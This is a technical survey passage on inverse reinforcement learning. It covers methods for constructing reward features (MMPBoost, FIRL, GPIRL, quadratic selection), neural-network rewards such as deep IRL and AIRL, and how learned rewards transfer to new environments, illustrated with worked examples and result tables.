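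Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) found another weakness when several imperfect people provide the data. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, they construct datasets that determine the reward almost perfectly, given correct limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. On these datasets, a maximum entropy method and a ranking method each have an error that does not shrink. Kim and colleagues' own method keeps every reward consistent with the limits, but someone has to supply the limits, and those rewards still include constant ones.

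These are worst cases for recovering the reward, not for imitation. Haug and colleagues' bound guarantees that a learner with a small teaching risk performs nearly as well as the teacher in the same environment, even if the learned reward would rank other policies badly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more favourable result for new environments when the reward is linear and the expert's behaviour fits a reward close to the true one. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from an error that shrinks with more data.

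A short feature list can reduce this sensitivity. Skalse and Abate's results on the discount factor and the dynamics depend on pairs of rewards that differ greatly but fit the same behaviour under slightly different assumptions. Restricting the set of possible rewards can exclude such pairs, and few short feature lists can express an arbitrary shaping term. But as Skalse and Abate point out, the restricted set must still contain the true reward, which it will not if the designer has left out a feature the expert cares about.

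## Can features be selected or combined automatically?

A designer often has many simple measurements, such as a car's speed and its distance to other cars, but does not know which ones the expert cares about or how they combine. Several methods build reward features from a list of such measurements. They can discard irrelevant measurements and find better functions of the relevant ones, but they cannot add new measurements, so they cannot capture a preference about something the list leaves out, such as the swerve in the driving example.

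### Adding one feature at a time

*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) introduced MMPBoost, an early method of this kind. It extends maximum margin planning (MMP), which learns a linear cost (a negative reward) for a route planner. MMP looks for weights that give the demonstrated path a lower cost than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the number of states the alternative visits off that path. To find the alternative that most violates this margin, MMP subtracts 1 from the cost of every state off the demonstrated path and runs the planner.

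If no linear combination of the measurements can explain the expert's route, the planner's path still differs from the demonstrated one after fitting. MMPBoost labels the states on the planner's path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from the measurements. It applies the classifier to every state on every map and adds the output as a new feature. This feature raises the cost of states that resemble the planner's mistakes and lowers the cost of states that resemble the expert's route. MMP then fits the weights again, and the cycle repeats.

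Ratliff and colleagues tested this on paths that people drew on overhead photographs. The only inputs were the brightness of each point, five blurred versions of it and a constant. Suppose trees have a brightness of 0.2, roads 0.5 and roofs 0.9. A cost that is linear in brightness cannot be lowest for roads, because 0.5 lies between the other two values, but a decision tree that splits at 0.35 and 0.7 can give roads the lowest cost. In the test, linear MMP learned nearly the same cost everywhere, so its planner took straight lines. MMPBoost first added a feature that largely detected roads, and its paths over a new area were much closer to the human ones. It even outperformed a version of linear MMP with extra features that the researchers had engineered for these images.

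In a second test, MMPBoost learned to steer a large off-road robot from 301 examples of remote-controlled driving. After a few rounds, its average loss was clearly lower than that of a cost function engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. However, MMPBoost started from the engineers' feature maps, so the test shows that boosting can improve on engineered features but not that it can replace them.

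Common planners such as A* need positive costs, and a weighted sum of classifier outputs can be negative. MMPBoost runs linear MMP inside every round to keep the costs positive, which makes it slow and awkward to program. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search* (2009), avoid the problem by adding each new function to the logarithm of the cost:

cost(x) = exp(α1 h1(x) + α2 h2(x) + ...).

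Here x is the list of measurements at a state, each h is a function learned in one round, and each α is a step size. If five rounds each raise a region's log cost by 0.5, its cost rises from 1 to 12.2. Five rounds in the other direction lower it to 0.08, which is still positive. After five rounds, one region can therefore cost about 150 times as much as another. This wide range suits off-road driving, where hitting a tree is far worse than crossing long grass. The method, called LEARCH, has no explicit complexity penalty and relies on stopping after a limited number of rounds. Ratliff and colleagues used it for hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving over natural terrain.

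### Building logical conjunctions

Boosting has trouble when most of the measurements are irrelevant. The classifier is trained only on the states on two paths, and when there are many measurements, an irrelevant one will often separate those states by chance. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) uses the whole state space instead. Its method, FIRL, starts with many component features, such as "the speed is 3" or "a police car is within two car lengths", and alternates between two steps. It first assigns a reward to every state so that the demonstrated actions are optimal, keeping the rewards as close as possible to what the current features can express. It then fits a regression tree to these rewards. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a conjunction of conditions, such as "fast and near a police car", and the leaves become the features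 for the next round.

A preference for speed except near the police requires a feature that combines speed with proximity to the police, because separate weights on the two cannot express it. The same is true of a reward for being near both a red and a blue object.

Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with other methods on a simulated three-lane highway where all other traffic moves at speed 1. The table shows the results for an expert who likes to drive fast but not in the right lane. The second-to-last column shows how far each policy's feature expectations are from the expert's.

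| Method | Wrong predictions of the expert's actions | Feature expectation distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Linear MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

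Boosting did not improve on linear MMP here. Both drove a short distance and then slowed to the speed of traffic. Levine and colleagues also tested a version that started with only a speed feature and let boosting add the others. This version matched the expert's average speed and predicted the expert's actions almost as well as FIRL, but it sometimes drove fast in the right lane. Its feature expectation distance was 3.5 times FIRL's, so the two behaved very differently despite similar prediction accuracy.

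Levine and colleagues point out that a reward built from the constructed features can also be transferred to any environment where the component features have a meaning. FIRL's main weakness is that it assumes the expert is optimal. If a driver changes lanes by mistake, FIRL has to find a reward under which the mistake was the right choice, which can require conjunctions of features that describe only that moment.

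### A prior over conjunctions

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim address this weakness by allowing for mistakes and preferring short explanations. A conjunction can include each measurement, include its negation or leave it out, so M measurements give up to 3^M conjunctions. The 31 measurements in their version of the highway task give more than 600 trillion. They therefore use a prior, a probability distribution that favours some sets of conjunctions before any data is used.

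The prior is based on the Indian buffet process, which goes through the measurements one at a time. The mth measurement joins each existing conjunction with probability n/m, where n is the number of earlier measurements in that conjunction. It also starts an average of α/m new conjunctions. With α = 1 and 31 measurements, the process produces about four conjunctions on average, but there is no upper limit, so more can be inferred if the data support them. Another part of the prior can switch a measurement off in every conjunction at once.

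The method then makes many small random changes, such as adding a measurement to a conjunction, negating a measurement or adjusting a weight. It tends to keep changes that better explain the expert's actions, assuming the expert chooses better actions more often than worse ones. How well a change explains the actions depends on the best attainable reward after each action, so the method has to solve the decision process again to test each change.

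In one test, an agent moves on a grid of coloured objects. The true reward is 1 when the agent is less than 3 cells from colour 1 and less than 2 cells from colour 2, −2 when only the first condition holds, and 0 otherwise. The method found four features, while FIRL found 21.

| Learned weight | Conjunction |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Less than 3 cells from colour 1, and less than 2 from colour 2 |
| −11.53 | Less than 3 cells from colour 1, but not less than 2 from colour 2 |
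| −7.29 | The same, and less than 9 cells from colour 3 |
| 0.51 | Not less than 9 cells from colour 3 |

The first two rows are exactly right, but colour 3 has no effect on the true reward. For an agent close to colour 1 alone, the learned reward is −18.8 if colour 3 is nearby and −11.0 if it is not. This error may do little harm on grids where colour 3 is nearly always within 9 cells. On a grid with few objects of that colour, the penalty would change from place to place for no reason. The error is easy to find because the features are short, readable logical formulas.

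Choi and Kim also predicted the routes of San Francisco taxis, using 500 trips on a network of 20,531 road segments. Their predicted routes matched 48.7 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 42.8 per cent for maximum entropy IRL and 32.9 per cent for the shortest path. The fairest comparison is with a similar Bayesian method, which scored 46.9 per cent using the same measurements without combining them. The conjunctions therefore seem to have added about two percentage points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.9 on the two scores.

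### Gaussian process rewards

Conjunctions need yes-or-no measurements, so someone has to divide distances and speeds into ranges first. Levine and colleagues removed this step in 2011 with GPIRL, the Gaussian process method described earlier, which accepts continuous measurements. Without the sigmoids that help it learn thresholds, its kernel is

k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σ λ_i (x_i − y_i)²).

Here x_i and y_i are the values of measurement i in the two states, β sets the typical size of the rewards, and λ_i is the relevance weight of measurement i. As a function of x, the kernel is a Gaussian bump centred on y, with a width of 1/√λ_i along measurement i. If λ_i is 4, the width is 0.5, and states that differ by 1 in that measurement can have quite different rewards. If λ_i is zero, the bump is infinitely wide in that direction, so the measurement has no effect. GPIRL learns the relevance weights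 from the demonstrations, so it selects measurements and chooses widths at the same time.

The method does not learn a separate reward for every state. It picks a limited set of inducing points, which are lists of measurement values, and learns the reward at each of them. Levine and colleagues used the values at every state the demonstrations visited, plus some random states. If u is the list of rewards at these points and K is the table of kernel values between them, the reward at any other state is

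r(x) = a1 k(x, x1) + a2 k(x, x2) + ..., where a = K⁻¹u.

The reward GPIRL learns is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, as in the earlier sections, except that the data determine the centres and widths. Inverting the kernel matrix K takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points, so GPIRL cannot use every state in a large environment as an inducing point.

To fit the rewards and the kernel, GPIRL adds two scores. The first is the log probability of the demonstrated actions under the maximum entropy model, which tolerates mistakes by the expert. The second is the log probability of the rewards under the Gaussian process,

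−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + constant,

which favours rewards that vary no more than necessary. For example, suppose β is 1 and two inducing points are one width apart. The first term is −0.6 if both have a reward of 1, and −2.5 if one has a reward of 1 and the other −1. GPIRL accepts the second pair only if it explains the demonstrations sufficiently better. On its own, however, this score grows without limit if all the rewards and relevance weights shrink towards zero. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on inducing points that become redundant, and use another penalty to favour kernels with few relevant measurements.

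### Far from the inducing points

Each bump shrinks with distance from its inducing point, so the learned reward approaches zero for measurement values far from those of every inducing point. Suppose the only measurement is the gap to the car ahead, in car lengths, and the inducing points are at gaps of 2 and 4, with rewards of −1 and +1. If β is 1 and the bumps have a width of 1, the reward at other gaps is as follows.

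| Gap (car lengths) | Learned reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 | 0.99 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The reward is sensible between the inducing points but not outside them. A driver who dislikes a gap of 2 almost certainly dislikes a collision more, yet the learned reward for a gap of 0 is only −0.16. The random inducing points help with this in the training environment, because if the expert could have hit the car ahead and never did, the first score favours a low reward at an inducing point with a gap of 0. They do not help with measurement values absent from the training environment.

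The standard deviation in the last column shows where the estimate is unreliable, though it treats the two fitted rewards as exact. At a gap of 0 it is 0.99, almost the same as before any data. GPIRL uses only the average. Levine and colleagues suggest that a cautious planner could use the standard deviation to avoid uncertain regions, or that the learner could request more expert demonstrations there.

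Distance here means a difference in measurements, not in location. Moving to a road in another city does not affect the learned reward if the gaps, speeds and lanes have values similar to those in the demonstrations. GPIRL can therefore work well on a new road but fail on a road from the demonstrations when the situation there is unfamiliar.

### Tests in new environments

Levine and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one random environment and then using it in four others, without new demonstrations. They measured how much true reward an agent loses by acting on the learned reward, as in the later robot arm test. They repeated each test eight times.

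On the grids of coloured objects, GPIRL learned rewards that matched the true one when there were two colours. Levine and colleagues then raised the number of colours to 12, which gives 24 distances, only two of them relevant, and GPIRL's rewards stayed as accurate. FIRL improved with more data but remained less accurate than GPIRL. The demonstrations contained mistakes, and FIRL learned a needlessly complicated reward that made the mistakes optimal.

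The highway test separated the methods more clearly. The expert drove as fast as possible but avoided going faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only slightly better than the other methods on the highway used for the demonstrations but far better on new ones, so testing only on the first highway would have missed most of the difference. If most police cars on the first highway happened to be in the right lane, for example, a penalty for speeding in that lane would fit that highway but fail on the next.

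The linear methods did badly with continuous distances, even on the training highway. GPIRL did about as well with human demonstrations as with simulated ones, which suggests its model of mistakes was reasonable for these drivers.

Levine and colleagues chose these tasks because they are hard for linear rewards. They expect the maximum entropy method to do about as well when the designer already has features that suit a linear reward. In the later robot arm test, the linear version needed fewer demonstrations once it had good features, which is consistent with this expectation.

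### Quadratic features

*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) keeps the reward linear and uses a fixed rule to generate candidate features, which are the state variables, their squares and the product of every pair. A state with d variables has d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, which is 14 for four variables and 27 for six.

The rule follows from what maximum entropy IRL matches. The learner's policy has to reproduce the expert's average for every feature. If the features include s_i, s_j and the product s_i s_j, it also has to reproduce

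covariance of s_i and s_j = E[s_i s_j] − E[s_i] E[s_j],

because all three averages on the right match. The quadratic features therefore guarantee that the learner visits states with the same mean and covariance as the expert's.

Suppose the expert keeps a cart 1 metre to the left of the centre half the time and 1 metre to the right the other half. The average position is 0, so a learner whose only feature is position can match the expert by never leaving the centre. Adding the squared position as a feature rules this out, because its average is 1. But a learner whose positions follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1 matches both averages, and it is most often near the centre, where the expert never is. Cubes and higher powers would capture more of the shape of the expert's distribution, but they would also add more candidate features to choose from.

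### Selecting among the candidates

Baimukashev and colleagues then discard most of the candidates. In the maximum entropy model, a trajectory's log probability, log P(τ), is its total reward minus a constant. A feature with a large weight should therefore tend to have totals that rise or fall with log P(τ). The method estimates log P(τ) without using the reward. It puts a small Gaussian on every recorded state and averages them to get a density, which is high where the expert's states are common. It then adds up the log densities of the states on a trajectory to estimate log P(τ).

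Next, it calculates the correlation ρ between each candidate's totals and these estimates over the n demonstrations. It ranks the candidates by the F-statistic,

F = (n − 2)ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

With 200 demonstrations, a correlation of 0.5 gives a score of 66, and a correlation of 0.1 gives a score of 2. The method keeps the highest-scoring features and learns their weights with maximum entropy IRL. Because it scores each candidate once, independently of the others, computation grows linearly with the number of candidates.

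The shortcut has drawbacks. Two nearly identical candidates both get high scores, while a candidate that is useful only together with another may get a low one. States can also be common because the dynamics lead there, whatever the expert wants. The most serious problem is that the method drops features for things the expert always avoids. If a careful driver never has a near miss, the near-miss total is zero in every demonstration, so it has no correlation with anything. The maximum entropy gradient would give this feature a negative weight, because it compares the demonstrations with other possible trajectories.

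Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. In CartPole, it balances a pole on a cart and scores 1 for every step the pole stays up, up to a maximum of 500. In Acrobot, it swings a two-link arm above a given height and loses 1 for every step this takes, so −500 means it never succeeded. The table gives the average true reward over ten simulations for policies trained on each learned reward.

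| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| Random selection | −846.9 | 8.4 | −499.8 |
| Hand-picked | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Automatic selection | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| True reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

The quadratic terms clearly matter, since the state variables alone failed on all three problems. Selecting among them helps less consistently. On Pendulum and Acrobot, using every candidate worked equally well, although the selected features reproduced the expert's distribution of states more closely. Selection made a large difference to the score only on CartPole, where the full set scored 114.7. The full set can express any reward that the selected features can, by giving the other features zero weight, so this score reflects a failure to find good weights.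 Baimukashev and colleagues suggest noise and accidental correlations as the cause.

The hand-picked features did well only on Pendulum, even though the researchers had refined them by trial and error. This shows that choosing features by hand can be difficult even for small systems, but another designer might have chosen better ones. The tests varied only the starting positions within each system, so they do not show whether the selected features transfer to another system.

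### When the measurements are a poor starting point

A nonlinear method can generalise badly even when it is given every relevant measurement. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, used a grid where each cell has a red or blue dot. The measurements are the colours of the nine dots in the 3 × 3 block around the agent. The reward is +1 if four of them are blue, −1 if five are, and 0 otherwise.

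GPIRL assumes that states with similar measurements have similar rewards, which is false here. If colours are coded as 0 and 1, changing one red dot to blue moves the state a distance of only 1, but can change the reward from +1 to −1. Two blocks with four blue dots each have the same reward, yet can differ in eight dots, a distance of 2.8. GPIRL did reasonably well in the training environment but lost much more reward in new ones than Jin and colleagues' method, which adds a second Gaussian process that first turns the nine colours into learned features. A designer who thought of counting the blue dots could have supplied a single measurement that determines the reward.

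Recent kernel methods also depend on someone deciding how to describe a state and which states count as similar. Anahtarci and colleagues replace a fixed feature list with a kernel over the agent's state, its action and the distribution of the whole population, as does *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*. The language model in GRACE can write conditions that no designer listed, but Sapora and colleagues still supply the recorded states that those conditions describe.

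Other methods derive features from the expert's policy instead of from measurements. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) uses the fact that small changes to an optimal policy do not change its expected reward to first order. It constructs basis functions whose combinations all satisfy this condition for the expert's policy. Many rewards satisfy it, so the method uses second derivatives to pick the one that penalises departures from the policy most heavily.

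In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Shehab, Tercan and Ozay look for the smallest set of features that can explain a reward that changes over time. Suppose a delivery robot's reward changes every hour, but is always a weighted sum of a reward for being near the depot and a reward for being near a charger. We can write a day's rewards as a table with one column for each hour and one row for each state and action. The table has 24 columns but a rank of 2, because all the columns can be built from two of them. Shehab and colleagues look for the lowest-rank table among the rewards that fit the expert's policy, and get the features from its columns. Minimising the rank directly is very hard, so they minimise the sum of the table's singular values, a standard substitute that makes the problem convex.

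The method needs a reward that varies from hour to hour. Otherwise, all the columns are equal and the only feature is the reward itself. The features are also lists of values for particular states and actions. They can still be used if the dynamics change, but a state that was not in the original table has no row, and without measurements it can't be related to the states that have one.

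## Do neural networks remove the need to design features?

A neural network can learn its own features. It passes its inputs through several layers of simple functions, and the last layer usually still computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which the earlier layers have learned. The designer no longer has to work out how measurements such as speed and distance combine, but still has to choose the network's inputs. The demonstrations also have to contain enough information to fit thousands of parameters instead of a few dozen weights.

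### Passing the gradient back through the network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum in the maximum entropy model with a network. For each parameter θ of the network, the derivative of the log likelihood is

Σ (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ,

where the sum runs over all states s. The first factor measures how the likelihood responds to a higher reward at s. The second comes from backpropagation, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time, starting from the output. In a linear reward, ∂r(s)/∂w is simply the feature, and the formula becomes the difference in feature totals from the first section.

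In the example with three driving trajectories, one drive in ten has a near miss, but the initial probability of a near miss under the model is one in three. The first factor for the near-miss state is the difference, −0.23, regardless of which network computes the reward. The network determines which parameters change in response, and therefore which other states also lose reward.

This method still computes the expected visits by solving the whole decision process under the current reward, so it needs known dynamics and a finite set of states. The fitting problem is also no longer convex, so training runs that start from different parameters can end with different rewards.

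### Comparison with Gaussian processes

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared their method, deep IRL, with GPIRL, the Gaussian process method, on the grids of coloured objects. In the demonstrations, 30 per cent of the actions were random. GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and deep IRL needed more to match it. In an example with 64 demonstrations, both recovered the reward far better than a linear model. Irrelevant colours reduced the performance of deep IRL slightly more than that of GPIRL.

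Deep IRL did better on the grid of red and blue dots, where four blue dots nearby earn +1 and five earn −1. With 128 demonstrations, it reconstructed the reward accurately, while GPIRL was right only for some of the patterns it had already encountered. A network suits this reward because its first layer can count. If n is the number of blue dots, the reward is exactly

max(0, n − 3) − 3 max(0, n − 4) + 3 max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6).

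For n = 5, this gives 2 − 3 = −1. Each term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so four units are enough. Wulfmeier and colleagues calculate that using logical conjunctions instead would require one for each of the 512 colour patterns.

In another experiment, the network received only a map of which object was in which cell, without the prepared features. It had to learn distances and counts through layers that combine information from each cell's neighbours. It needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of the version with prepared features. It could not have outperformed that version, because the true reward was defined in terms of those features.

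### Which derivatives a network still needs

Deep IRL differentiates the reward only with respect to the network's parameters, so the inputs can change discontinuously. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also allows discontinuous inputs. AIRL uses the same form of classifier as GRACE, with a network f as the reward. Its policy optimiser uses only the reward's values, so AIRL never differentiates f with respect to states or actions.

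Levine and Koltun's local likelihood method does need those derivatives, and a ReLU network gives it only half of what it needs. The network is made of flat pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist. Suppose the one-step agent, who pays u²/2 for effort and chooses u = 0.5, has a reward given by a ReLU network with slope m at that action. Then g = m − 0.5 and H = −1, and the local log likelihood is

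−½ (m − 0.5)² − 0.919.

The score is highest when the slope m is 0.5, whatever the network does elsewhere. A reward that keeps rising at that slope gets the same score as one that collapses at u = 0.51. The sharpness term, which measured how strongly the agent preferred its action, is now constant.

A designer who wants to use the local method can instead choose a smooth activation function, such as the softplus, l log(1 + exp(z/l)). This is a rounded ReLU whose slope is the sigmoid used earlier to replace a step. If the scale l is too small, the curvature at the demonstrated action nearly disappears again. With the bend at 0.4, it is 1.97 when l = 0.1, but only 0.005 when l = 0.01. The squared outputs in guided cost learning also solve the problem, because they give the cost some curvature within each piece.

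### Neural costs on a real robot

Finn and colleagues used guided cost learning to train neural-network costs with roughly 3,000 to 16,000 parameters from a few dozen demonstrations in simulation. On a real robot pouring almonds into a cup, they compared the network with a simpler cost, a squared linear function of the same inputs. The robot's success rate was 84.7 per cent with the network and zero with the simpler cost. Pouring requires the robot to keep its cup upright until it reaches the target and then tip it. Under the simpler, quadratic cost, the best tilt can change only in proportion to the distance from the target, so it cannot stay at zero and then rise suddenly.

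Their evidence on hand-designed costs is only an anecdote. They wrote a cost for placing a plate in a dish rack, and the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate during learning. With the learned cost, the robot succeeded in every trial, even when they trained a new policy for a different slot. The new slot was between slots used in the demonstrations, so this was an easy test of generalisation.

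The network needed help to keep its cost well shaped. Besides the penalty that favours steady progress, Finn and colleagues penalised sudden changes in the rate at which the cost falls:

Σ [(c_{t+1} − c_t) − (c_t − c_{t−1})]²,

where c_t is the cost at step t. If the cost along a trajectory is 9, 6, 3, 0, the penalty is zero. If it is 9, 9, 9, 0, the penalty is 81. The term therefore discourages costs that act like an indicator of success, which would be hard for the policy optimiser to follow. It improved performance in all four simulated settings, and without it the robot failed to insert a peg into a hole. The steady-progress penalty helped in three of the four. Both penalties are assumptions about the task, so the designer still supplies knowledge, though in a different form.

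### Images as inputs

For the pouring task, the robot had to find the target cup with its camera. Finn and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on 3,000 images from the demonstrations. The cost network received two points that the autoencoder had learned to track, along with the position and velocity of the gripper. They also tried to learn a cost directly from pixels, but this failed because the problem was too underdetermined.

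More recent work starts from vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. For example, *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses them to predict dense rewards, which give the robot feedback throughout a task. If the designer freezes the pretrained network and learns only a weighted sum of its outputs, the reward is again linear, now in those outputs, and the maximum entropy fit is a convex problem.

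An autoencoder can still miss features the expert cares about, because it keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the image. A crack in the cup covers very few pixels, so the learned features could easily omit it. No weights on those features could then express a preference for intact cups.

### Where nobody went

A network assigns a reward to every input, including inputs far from any demonstration. In the training environment, the gradient lowers the reward of states that the expert avoided but the current policy is expected to visit. But a state that exists only in a new environment has no demonstrated or expected visits during training, so its reward depends entirely on parameters fitted to other states.

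The earlier example of following distance shows how a ReLU network extrapolates differently from a Gaussian process. The inducing points were gaps of 2 and 4 car lengths, with rewards of −1 and +1. A ReLU network can fit both with the line "gap minus 3". At a gap of 0, this gives −3, which is more sensible than the Gaussian process's −0.16. At a gap of 20, it gives +17, while the Gaussian process gives almost 0. A planner using the network's reward would therefore fall as far behind as it could. The spinning robot arm in the tests by Tien and colleagues exploited this kind of extrapolation. The neural cost in the roundabout tests also did far worse on new roads than on familiar ones.

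More data from the same environment cannot remove all of the ambiguity. If an expert follows the maximum entropy model and visits every state, Lazzati and Metelli write every reward that explains the behaviour as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] + λ log π(a | s),

where π is the expert's policy, s′ is the next state, and λ sets how much the expert values randomness. V can be any function of the state, so there is one free number per state even when the policy is known perfectly. In states the expert never reaches, the reward can take any value at all.

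All these rewards lead to the same behaviour in the original environment, but they can lead to different behaviour in another. In one test by Fu and colleagues, a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The wall leaves a gap on the left during training and on the right afterwards. A reward for being at the goal and a reward for following the left-hand path both explain the demonstrations, but the second sends the point into the wall once the gap moves.

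### Averaging the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli ask what a learner should do in a new environment if it has no information beyond the demonstrations. Picking any reward that fits the demonstrations is optimistic, and planning for the worst such reward can be too cautious. They propose the policy with the smallest average loss over all the rewards that fit. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over a set of rewards equals its value under the average reward, or centroid. The learner therefore only has to plan once, using the centroid.

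The average depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner sees any data. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by limiting the size of the values and advantages that a reward produces, rather than the reward itself. An action's advantage here is its value minus the value of the best action, so it is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The centroids then have simple formulas. For an expert who always acts optimally, the reward in each visited state is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. For a maximum entropy expert, the free function V averages out and the reward is log π(a | s), up to scale. An action the expert takes 80 per cent of the time gets −0.22, and one taken 20 per cent of the time gets −1.61.

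These rewards favour repeating the expert's actions. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies still favoured the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. Someone who wanted the agent to reach the same place would consider this a failure, but the data contain no evidence that the place mattered more than the actions. So far the method works only with tables of states, so it has no features for relating a new state to a familiar one.

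Fu and colleagues had considered the same reward, log π(a | s), and found that it can fail when the dynamics change. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this but defend the reward as the best choice on average without further assumptions. To generalise what the expert was trying to achieve, the learner has to assume something about the reward.

### When AIRL's reward transfers

AIRL's assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues split the network into two parts,

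f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s),

and keep only g as the reward. The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of the learned reward that belongs to the training environment. If the dynamics are deterministic and training succeeds fully, g equals the true reward and h equals the value of each state, each up to a constant.

The guarantee also requires the true reward to depend only on the state, which excludes the penalty on large actions that Levine and Koltun used in their tests with a known reward. The remaining condition is that the training dynamics connect all the states through chains of links, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

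The five-cell world used to illustrate teaching risk breaks this last condition, because the agent must move one cell left or right at every step and so alternates between odd and even cells. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner could add 1.9 to the reward of every even cell and subtract 1.9 from that of every odd cell without changing which behaviour is best. If a new version of the world let the agent stand still, an agent following this altered reward would settle in cell 4 instead of the most valuable cell, cell 5. Letting the agent stand still during training would have ruled out this reward.

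In the test with the moving wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Fu and colleagues also learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for a policy copied from the intact robot. The learned reward therefore transferred to the altered robot, but worked much less well than the true reward.

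Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when no transfer is involved. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 when the reward could also depend on actions.

### Tests from 2026

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) tested linear and neural rewards on 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. Every reward used the same 20 hand-chosen features, which described the ice and weather, the ship, and its position relative to its destination. After learning each reward, they froze it and trained new agents on it from scratch. The table shows how well each method predicted the moves of ships not used in training, and how often the new agents reached held-out destinations.

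| Reward | Average log probability per move | Destinations reached |
|---|---|---|
| None (random legal moves) | −1.90 | 9% |
| Linear | −1.76 | 18% |
| Neural, may depend on the action | −1.49 | 59% |
| Neural, AIRL's state-only part | −1.43 | 81% |

With the linear reward, agents learned to loiter in high-reward areas instead of finishing the voyage. The state-only reward transferred best, which agrees with AIRL's theory, although the map and the effects of each move stayed the same. But the linear reward did best on a third measure, for which Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated complete routes directly from the learned rewards. Its routes stayed close to the real ones, while the first neural reward produced routes at least 12 times too long, even though it predicted the next move well.

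A second study, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026), measures the learned reward itself in unvisited states. The method learns from many agents with different preferences in the same environment. It models each agent's choices with a weighted sum of shared functions, which networks can represent, and converts each function into a reward feature. Each agent's reward is then a weighted sum of these learned features, plus a fixed offset. The reward learned for an agent can be sensible even in states that agent never visited, because other agents' choices have shaped the features.

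The comparison method, GenPQR, comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), and here it fits each agent separately. The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that an agent had not visited but other agents had. Each of the 128 agents made 500 decisions.

| Simulation | Shared features | Separate fits |
|---|---|---|
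| Motorway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Navigation through four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommending items to users | 0.78 | 0.18 |

Tran and colleagues then changed the recommender to show users less of their favourite genre, which pushed them into unfamiliar states. For every extra 10 percentage points of time spent in such states, policies based on the separate fits lost 17.6 points of normalised return, while policies based on the shared features had no measurable loss.

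The simulations suited this method because the true rewards combined just four hidden preferences. Sharing also works only if the agents who visit a state differ enough. With four independent preferences, at least four agents with suitably different tastes must visit each state, or some combination of preferences remains undetermined there. Every test state had been visited by at least one agent, so the results do not show how the learned features behave in unvisited states.

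## Can people or language models supply features that generalise?

A neural network that learns a reward from demonstrations must use the same data to learn which properties of a state matter and how the expert weighs them. Several methods separate these problems by first learning the features from input that concerns only the features, then fitting a reward to a small number of demonstrations or comparisons.

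Researchers have tested these methods by holding out robot arm positions, people's preferences, tasks or objects. A feature that works in new positions may still fail with a new object, so good results in one test do not guarantee good results in another.

### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

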